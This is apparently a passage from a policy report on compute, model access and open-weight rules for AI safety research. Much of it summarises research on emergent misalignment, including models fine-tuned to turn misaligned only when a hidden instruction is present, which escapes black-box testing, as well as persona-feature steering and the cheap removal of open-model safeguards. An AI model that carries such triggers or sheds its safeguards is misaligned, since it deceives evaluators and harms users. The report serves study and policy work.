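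One large machine makes big experiments possible and keeps computing under public control. It also commits a country to one generation of chips, and a single group's training run can delay hundreds of smaller projects. NAIRR's mix of suppliers gives researchers more options, including closed models that no government owns, but it is harder to organise and depends more on donors.

California's Senate Bill 53, from September 2025, is best known for its safety duties on the largest AI developers, but it also provides for a group of academics, officials and others to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster should be part of the University of California if possible. The group has to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The law doesn't guarantee that the cluster will be built, and this part of it takes effect only if the legislature provides money for it. CalCompute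 is meant to advance AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, which would include nearly any responsible project, and the law doesn't set a share for safety research.

### The share that goes to safety

None of these systems seems to publish the share of its computing that goes to safety research. NAIRR publishes the title and summary of each project, so someone could sort the projects by subject, as others have done with conference papers. To calculate safety research's share of the computing, they would also need NSF to publish the GPU-hours each project used, because one large training run can use more than a hundred small studies.

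The NAIRR Pilot says its first call for projects emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". Argonne's version of the next call listed research on safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of 13 focus areas. The word "safety" doesn't appear in the six areas that Michael and Middelkoop list for September 2025, though one combines AI for scientific discovery with interpretability, security and trust. Safety researchers can still apply, but they now compete with a much wider range of projects.

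The companies' pledges provide another rough measure of the share of computing that goes to safety research. Those with a dollar value total about $57 million, of which only OpenAI's $1 million, less than 2%, is clearly set aside for work on safety, evaluations and effects on society. The true share of use could be much higher, because safety researchers can also apply for Microsoft's or Nvidia's computing.

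Some NAIRR projects are safety research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into output that looked normal. Another project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, will let researchers across the country examine the internal calculations of large language models. It runs on a shared system with hundreds of recent GPUs, so a group with four small chips could study a model too large for its own machine. Sharing one running model among many groups is probably a better use of public chips than giving each group enough to run its own copy.

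### Whether people or chips are the tighter limit

Some evidence suggests that a lack of talent limits AI research more than a lack of computing power. In *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies. More of them named talent than compute as important to their projects' success, as a priority for extra money and as a limit on which projects they took up. University researchers did not report using significantly less compute than those in companies, nor were they more worried about getting it. Researchers who already used a lot of compute were the most concerned about future access.

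Chen and colleagues reached a compatible result using 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They could calculate the computing capability of the hardware for 5,360 of these papers. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the total capability but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking within its subject and year. Adding hardware to the statistical model increased the share of variation between papers that it explained by less than half a percentage point.

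Papers that used more hardware were somewhat more likely to be highly cited. About 14.5% of the papers in the top fifth by hardware were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. Hao and colleagues also found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited work, although the number of GPUs alone mattered little. Neither study shows that more computing power leads to more citations, because rich universities also attract well-known researchers.

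A larger problem is that both studies mostly describe completed projects. A researcher who drops an idea because it needs 64 GPUs doesn't publish a paper on it, and someone who never had the chips may choose a different subject and not notice a shortage. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, most respondents said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. The studies are good evidence that researchers can do influential work with four GPUs, but they provide much less evidence about work that requires more, such as training several large models that differ only in their data and comparing how they behave.

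The field has also changed since the Georgetown survey. Foundation models featured in 2% of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected for 2022 and in 35% of those for 2024, so many of the survey respondents probably worked on smaller systems. The median hardware in the papers that Chen and colleagues studied became almost 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025, mainly because of newer chips. A group that kept its 2020 machines would have fallen well behind the typical published paper.

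AI agents may also make a lack of engineers less of a limit on university research than a lack of chips. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did nearly all the engineering but chose and judged their experiments badly. A professor with such agents needs fewer programmers and can start more experiments, which use more computing. Owen and Bye gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours for one research task, enough to occupy four GPUs for a month.

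Canada's first safety grants of C$100,000 could each support up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year, or rent four GPUs for about a year with no money left for researchers. A funder could pay for the researchers and let them apply to a shared system for computing, but this works only if the decision comes before their contracts end. A NAIRR applicant who waits three months for a decision and three weeks for access has used up more than a quarter of a one-year grant.

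## Access to models: closed systems and open weights as research tools

Researchers who have enough chips still need a model to study. They can download an open-weight model and run any experiment on it, but the most capable models are usually closed, and the companies that run them decide how much outsiders can see and do.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into three kinds. A tester with black-box access can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access lets the tester read and change those calculations freely and fine-tune the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also counts the training data and the saved copies from training as part of white-box access.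 Most open-weight models come without the data and saved copies, and some companies sell fine-tuning without showing a model's internal calculations, so the table lists these training materials and fine-tuning separately.

| What the researcher has | What it allows | A question it can help answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Sending requests and reading answers | Will the model help someone plan an attack? |
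| Hosted fine-tuning | Training the model on new examples, on a company's servers | Is a dangerous ability missing, or has safety training only hidden it? |
| Weights | Reading and changing internal activity, and saving copies at any point in fine-tuning | Which internal features produce a behaviour? |
| Training data and records | Tracing a behaviour to its source, and repeating the training with changes | Where did the model learn the behaviour? |

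Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum for a useful audit and notes that it lets testers see how a system behaves in practice and use the same test on models of any design.

Prompting can miss problems because nobody can try every possible request. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open-weight models on harmful medical advice, and every request in the training examples included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. When later requests on unrelated subjects included the instruction, the models gave misaligned answers 12–23% of the time, compared with at most 1% without it. A tester who didn't know about the instruction would probably have passed all three models.

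Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model hides or refuses to use, but researchers who can fine-tune only through a company's service can't see much of what happens during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, faced this limit when they repeated the insecure-code experiment of Betley and colleagues. With open-weight models, they saved a copy every few training steps and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment yet, so stopping there would have avoided the misalignment that came later.

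Schreiber and Goldstein had no such copies for GPT-4o, a closed model, so they had less evidence about when the misalignment began and couldn't look for the right place to stop training. Instead they made each training step much smaller, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding skill.

Companies have reason to limit access, because an outsider who sees enough of a model's internal calculations may be able to work out parts of its design or even recover some of the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies can manage most of this risk. For example, a company can let testers run white-box experiments through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. The paper suggests black-box access for a minor update and white-box access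 for a model far more capable than its predecessors.

Outside evaluators also need enough time with a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give them "appropriate" access, and treats at least 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with so little time can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that fail. A longer period has a drawback, since the company may change the model before releasing it.

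### Credits and their terms

University researchers mostly pay for access to closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic also give some researchers free API credits, and one such credit helped pay for the work of Betley and colleagues. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, accepts that credits give universities tools they couldn't otherwise afford, but warns that the credits may steer research towards subjects that suit the supplier and make results harder to reproduce. Marciniak doesn't measure either effect, but suppliers do have power over research, because their terms of service can define what research they permit and when they may suspend an account.

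Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits pay for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning these models on its own computers. If GPU time cost $2 an hour, $50,000 would buy 25,000 GPU-hours, enough to run four GPUs for more than eight months. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes earlier offers of research grants starting at $5,000 and teaching credits of $250 per student.

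Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* suggests subjects including how narrow fine-tuning changes a model's general behaviour, when models learn to cheat on their training goals, and how to make safeguards survive later fine-tuning. Applicants had until 25 September to send a one-page summary, and the company planned to review proposals within a week. The criteria include relevance, feasibility, simplicity and whether a proposed test would measure the ability it is meant to measure. This last check is sensible given what Ren and colleagues found about safety benchmarks. Successful applicants get model access and support for up to six months.

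Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) sets these conditions:

- Credits expire after 12 months.
- The grant pays no university overhead, so the university has to waive its usual charge or find the money elsewhere.
- Researchers keep their work, but the company gets a permanent licence to use it, including to train its own models.
- Researchers need the company's written approval before they publish anything that names it or is based on its materials.

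The last condition is the most serious. The company's materials include its services, so the rule seems to cover most work done with Tinker, and the terms set no deadline for approval. There is no public sign that the company has blocked a paper, and a university can negotiate a separate agreement. Still, a researcher who found an embarrassing fault in Inkling, the company's own model, while using Tinker would need the company's permission to publish. Because Inkling's weights are open, the researcher could instead download them, repeat the work on other chips and publish without permission, which isn't possible with a closed model.

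A company can also change a closed model while someone is studying it. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Researchers objected that Anthropic was altering the model's behaviour without telling users, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski's account is brief and forms part of an argument for a large open research programme. Such a policy would matter to safety researchers because they often train other models on a closed model's answers. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, for example, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on advice that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written. An automatic filter could flag such work as an attempt to build a competitor. If the filter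 then worsened the answers, the researchers might mistake its effect for a property of the data.

When a company updates or retires a closed model, outsiders may no longer be able to check published results on it. Charnock and colleagues point out that others can repeat a test independently only if the company keeps the same version available. Schreiber and Goldstein could repeat the GPT-4o experiment because OpenAI still offered the version from August 2024. Researchers can keep their own copy of an open-weight model for as long as they like.

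### Protection for people who test models

Researchers who try to make a model misbehave may break the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary promises to people who test models in good faith and in the public interest:

- A legal safe harbour, under which the company would not take legal action against testers who follow established practice for reporting security flaws.
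- A technical safe harbour, under which it would not close their accounts for the testing.

The proposal's main condition was that a company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both kept that judgement for themselves at the time. Without this condition, a company could promise protection and then withdraw it from anyone whose findings it disliked.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, adopted part of the idea. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing users' private data and following the company's procedure for reporting flaws. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, whereas the Thinking Machines terms set no time limit on approval. Signing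 is voluntary, and the promise covers evaluators to whom a company has given access, so it may not protect a student with an ordinary account.

American law has changed less. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, declined to exempt AI safety testing from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from AI companies' own terms and account bans, which an exemption would not have changed. No federal law seems to have protected such testing since, so most American testers still depend on what each company promises.

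### Emergent misalignment, from GPT-4o to small open models

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly more generally, is a good case for comparing what closed and open models allow researchers to do. Betley and colleagues discovered it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and other researchers have since studied it mostly in open-weight models.

The best-known figure, that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, depends a good deal on the questions. It comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and,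 to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. Most later studies use nearly the same scoring.

Betley and colleagues also tried open models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Even in the Qwen model, the effect was weak, and many of the fine-tuned model's answers made little sense.

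In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues set out to produce a clearer effect in smaller models. They replaced the insecure code with three sets of bad advice, on medicine, risky investments and extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and about 99% of the answers were coherent, compared with 67% for the earlier open model. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, 1/64 as many as the Qwen model. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of this kind of research, cites lower rates, under 10%, for some Llama and Gemma models trained on the sports advice.

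Turner and colleagues also made the change inside the model very small. Most of these studies fine-tune with adapters, which leave the original weights alone and add a correction:

W′ = W + B × A

W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only B and A, so it sets r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 5,120 by 5,120 table with r = 1, that is 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter at r = 1. A change this small is much easier to examine than a change to billions of weights.

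Small models also made the experiments cheap. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each fine-tuning run takes 20 to 75 minutes on a single recent GPU, which costs about $0.70 to $2.50 at $2 an hour. A group with four of those GPUs could do at least 75 runs a day, though testing the models takes extra time.

The most useful thing open weights allowed was a check on OpenAI's explanation of the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, worked at OpenAI and could look inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. Then they proceeded in three steps:

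1. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
2. They turned each of these up artificially in the ordinary GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
3. They looked at the texts that activated those ten. The most influential feature responded to toxic characters, so they called it the "toxic persona".

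Turning this feature down in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. The OpenAI team also found emergent misalignment in versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had received no safety training, an experiment outsiders could not run. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the main analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using autoencoders that other researchers had published. After fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. After good advice on the same subjects, they almost never did. To turn a feature up or down, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's internal state:

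new state = old state + α × the feature's direction

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, strengthening one feature linked to "harmful assistant" characters produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, without any fine-tuning on bad advice. Weakening a feature in another misaligned Gemma model brought its rate of misaligned answers close to 1%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the result depends on which feature is changed. OpenAI's explanation therefore holds up fairly well in models that anyone can download.

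Nadaf, an independent researcher, studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a small group of directions in its internal activity that distinguish reckless from careful speakers. Nadaf then blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. The method also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being trained on, so developers can't yet use it as a remedy.

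### When small models mislead

Schreiber and Goldstein found that a result from one model did not carry over to most others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. For each open model they also trained a version on secure code. They ran everything twice and compared the average alignment scores. GPT-4o became misaligned, as before. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became misaligned in both runs, and three others in one run. A researcher who had tested only models below 200 billion parameters could have concluded that fine-tuning on insecure code is mostly harmless.

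Neither of the two models that reliably showed the effect would fit uncompressed on a typical academic researcher's four GPUs, which makes the effect harder to study at universities. Hosted services such as Tinker help because they let researchers rent computing time and still work with an open model.

The result also seems to conflict with the strong effects in much smaller models. The training data probably explains part of this, since bad advice produces misalignment more effectively than insecure code. But Schreiber and Goldstein also tried medical data, and the link with model size became stronger (the correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.90). The amount of training may also matter. Their runs had 43 updates of 128 examples each, while the settings of Vetter and colleagues imply around 340 updates of 16. If misalignment appears late in training, some of the small models' runs may have ended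 before it appeared. This is a guess from the published settings, and testing it would require an experiment that varied only the number of updates.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to settle such disagreements by testing eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets with the same procedure. They found no clear link between a model's size and how susceptible it was. They ran each combination only once, so they could have missed a moderate link by chance, but their result makes a firm threshold at 200 billion parameters doubtful.

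They also give a reason to distrust comparisons that use one overall rate. Their 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. A small model might match a frontier model's overall rate and still be a poor stand-in for it, if one mostly deceives people and the other mostly insults them.

Low rates of misaligned answers are also hard to interpret, because harmless data can produce them. *Position* reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on unusual but harmless tastes, one set aesthetic and the other about excrement. A rate of 5% after training on malicious data is therefore weak evidence about the effect of malice. On the 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and insecure code presented as teaching material, which had pointed to intention as the cause in GPT-4o. The model gave misaligned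 answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the teaching version. Those figures would count against intention as the cause if harmless data did not produce similar rates.

Some findings have carried over between models. Bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code in GPT-4o, just as in the small models, and similar persona features appeared in models from four companies. A positive result in a small model is a good reason to test a large one, but a negative result is much weaker evidence because the behaviour may need abilities that the small model lacks.

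How much the lack of access to closed models limits research depends on the subject. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones and well ahead of the GPT-4o of 2024. The main obstacle to studying emergent misalignment is therefore the cost of running large models, and access matters less. But some dangerous abilities appear first in the newest closed models, and outsiders who must wait months to study them may start only after the public is using the model. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, said that his group uses the leading open-weight models and that they speed up safety research, but warned that nobody can stop people from misusing them as they become more capable.

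### Models that come with their training data

In the last part of their study, Vetter and colleagues tried to find out where the persona features come from, and open weights were not enough for this. Meta, Alibaba and Google have not published the four models' training data, so the researchers searched a million web documents from an open collection instead. The features were most active on stories about villains, domination and malicious machines. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

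This suggests that the form of the text matters as well as its subject. It can't show where the models' villainous characters came from, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on those documents. With a fully open model, researchers could search the actual training data, remove the suspect documents, retrain the model and see whether the features still formed. The result would help developers decide what to filter out before training.

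Retraining a model is expensive. Researchers can reduce the cost by starting from a copy saved partway through training, if the developer has published one, or by using a small model, though results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

Companies have little commercial reason to publish their training data, because doing so would help competitors and might invite copyright claims. Public money has therefore paid for some of the main fully open models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. The money funds a five-year project to build fully open models for scientific research and tools for using them. The total is about 55 times what the Olmo 3 project's computing would have cost at $2 a GPU-hour, so it could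 pay for several generations of models as well as the staff. The project's stated purpose is scientific discovery, but safety researchers can also use whatever it publishes. About half of its funding depends on Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

Switzerland paid for Apertus mainly through its public universities and national supercomputer. The first version, from September 2025, came in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The computing was worth about $12 million at the same price, and it gave Switzerland a larger model whose training data and methods any researcher can inspect. If a hundred safety projects use it, the computing will have cost about $120,000 per project.

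In the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) stress that users of openly licensed models also need data, computing power and skills, which many countries lack. No AI system has yet met the international standard for digital public goods, a label for open technology that serves development.

The fully open models are also still fairly small. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and the largest in the first Apertus release has 70 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein found the insecure-code effect consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so a researcher who wants to trace the effect to the training data may have trouble producing it in a model whose data are public.

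## Low barriers for less capable open models: where to draw the line

Much safety research depends on open models, so rules that made them harder to publish or modify would hinder that research too. In the 2024 *Science* paper that called for a third of AI budgets to go to safety, Bengio and colleagues advised governments to protect low-risk academic research "by avoiding undue bureaucratic hurdles for small, predictable AI models". They wanted the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems.

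That advice doesn't mention open weights, but it extends naturally to them:

1. The harm a model can do rises with its capability.
2. A model well behind the frontier therefore adds little to the dangers that already exist.
3. Many legal duties cost a small group about as much as a large company, so they burden the small group far more.
4. Therefore legal duties should begin only near the frontier, and people should be free to publish, study and modify open models below it.

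### Whether less capable means less dangerous

The first premise is generally true. In tests by Ren and colleagues, more capable chat models usually contained more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The main exception is a specialised model, which can be small and do badly on general tests but still be strong in one dangerous field. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that covered only very large and expensive models.

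Small models aren't always predictable either. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model with half a billion parameters. But a model that weak can do little damage even when it behaves badly, so its unpredictability matters mostly to researchers.

The second premise is less secure, because a model's distance from the frontier doesn't show what it can do. For example, a joint report by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) says that in September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The developer said this ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

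The comparison comes from a competitor of Zhipu, so it deserves some caution, although the US standards agency NIST also rated the model the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks. If the comparison is right, an open model can trail the best closed models and still have an ability that a leading company recently thought too dangerous to release. The second premise is much more likely to hold for a model that is weak in every dangerous field than for one that is only a few months behind.

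Whether the third premise holds depends on what the law requires. Suppose the paperwork for a new model costs $50,000 in staff time and legal advice. That would be half of a $100,000 grant, but only 0.0005% of the $10 billion that Anthropic may have spent on research in the first half of 2026. A duty to report serious accidents costs almost nothing until there is an accident, so the premise is a better argument against routine paperwork than against every duty. There seems to be no good measurement of what AI laws cost university groups.

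### The case for wider openness

Some people would keep even very capable models open, partly to spread power. When a few companies control the best models, they decide who may use them, for what purpose and at what price. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel accept that open weights give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they couldn't otherwise use. Their longer report, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. GitHub also recorded many more contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

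Releasing a model's weights spreads the ability to use models more than the ability to make them, and a developer can keep its next model closed. The House committees mention reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

A second reason is that outsiders can expose an open model's faults without a company's permission, though nobody can make every user install a corrected version. When outsiders find a fault in a closed model, the company can correct it for all its customers at once.

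A third argument concerns the right comparison. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that policymakers should look at marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals commit 1,000 successful frauds a year with existing tools. An open model would raise the number to 1,200, but banks would use the same model to stop 150 of them. The model's marginal risk is then 50 frauds a year. A study that showed only that criminals could use the model for fraud would not measure this risk.

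Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for analysing the marginal risk of open models: describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They found that most studies of misuse skipped some of these steps, and that in many areas the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk. Their criticism of the research was fair in 2024, but it doesn't show that the marginal risk was low, and models have improved greatly since then.

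The comparison also has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this standard is a moving target. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the total rises by

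1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

Regulators could compare each model with the tools available in some fixed year, rather than with those available at its release. But this would hold later developers responsible for risks that earlier releases had already created. A sensible assessment would probably report both comparisons.

### The case for tighter limits

The main argument for limits is that a developer can't take back an open-weight model. If someone misuses a closed model, the developer can close the account or change the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't cut off their access or change their copies, and usually can't see how they use them. Licence terms help little against people who intend to break the law.

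Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing this to Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of compute. Petropoulos and colleagues report that people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. According to Özcan and colleagues, users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. A developer should therefore judge an open model by what it can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

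Because release is permanent and delay isn't, extra testing can be worthwhile even if disaster is unlikely. A simple rule is to delay if

p × H × s > B × t

Here p is the chance that the model would enable a serious harm, H is the size of the harm and s is the chance that more testing would prevent it. B is the yearly benefit of release and t is the delay in years. Suppose the benefit is $20 million a year and the tests take six months, so the delay costs $10 million. The other numbers are invented too:

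| Model | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Chance that tests prevent it | Value of testing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the frontier | 1% | $10 billion | 50% | $50 million | Delay |
| Small research model | 1% | $100 million | 50% | $0.5 million | Release |

The same rule can therefore support strict testing for one open model and almost none for another.

Supporters of openness can reply that restraint achieves little if someone else releases a similar model. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. If there is a 90% chance that a rival's model would enable the same harm, testing the near-frontier model is worth only $5 million, and delay is no longer worth its cost. This is a strong objection to limits in a single country, but it is weaker if the delay gives defenders time to repair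 their systems.

Evidence of actual misuse is growing, but it doesn't always show what the open model added. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would need to know whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model or older tools.

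### How the laws draw the line

The European Union and California both start from training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins and outsiders can estimate roughly afterward. The table shows how long a laboratory with four GPUs would need to reach each legal threshold and what the chips would cost at $2 an hour. It uses the earlier optimistic figure of 5 × 10²² FLOP a year.

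| Training compute | Legal meaning | Time on four GPUs | Cost of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU: probably a general-purpose model | 2 years | $140,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU: presumed to pose systemic risk | 200 years | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California: frontier model | 2,000 years | $140 million |

Hardly any university group could cross the two higher thresholds with its own machines, but a national supercomputer could. At the same efficiency, all 10,000 GPUs of the Swiss system would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

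**The European Union.** The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model which generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission compares this with a model of about one billion parameters and a large dataset. A common rule of thumb gives the same picture:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer can use 10²³ FLOP to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than the Apertus developers used. This threshold is only a guide, and models on either side of it can be exceptions.

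Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documents for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If a model is free and open source, its developer only needs the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, the model's licence has to let anyone use, change and share it without payment, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use. Many open-weight models with restrictive licences won't qualify.

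The open-source exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

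The largest first-generation model from Apertus, a public project, took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 67 times the lower threshold and two-thirds of the higher one. It can therefore qualify for the open-source exemption, and its developers already publish the datasets that the summary has to describe. But a model trained with 50% more compute would cross the higher threshold and lose the exemption, even if it was far less capable than the best models.

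People who modify a model have even fewer obligations. They become its legal provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and then they have to document only their changes. For the large Apertus model, a third is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 45 years on four GPUs. A typical emergent misalignment experiment uses less than a millionth of that. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows that the law also exempts models used only for research before they are placed on the market. Publishing the weights can end this exemption, because the Commission treats a download as one way of placing a model on the market.

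The EU changed the AI Act in May 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The higher threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in September. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

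California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. It would also have covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to test their models, pay for yearly audits and be able to shut the models down. The shutdown requirement fits open weights badly, because a developer can't shut down other people's copies.

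After the veto, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that it keeps the 10²⁶ mark and adds a test of revenue:

| Developer | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| No model above 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| Model above 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue up to $500 million | Publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents |
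| Model above 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue above $500 million | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of risk assessments |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law has no general exemption for open weights, but it is lenient toward researchers who modify other people's models. A frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the law's threshold, so a university doesn't become one by fine-tuning a very large open model.

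Before passing the bill, California's lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that they also excluded models below the compute threshold, and describes the result as "a very light-touch approach". Yet the law states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

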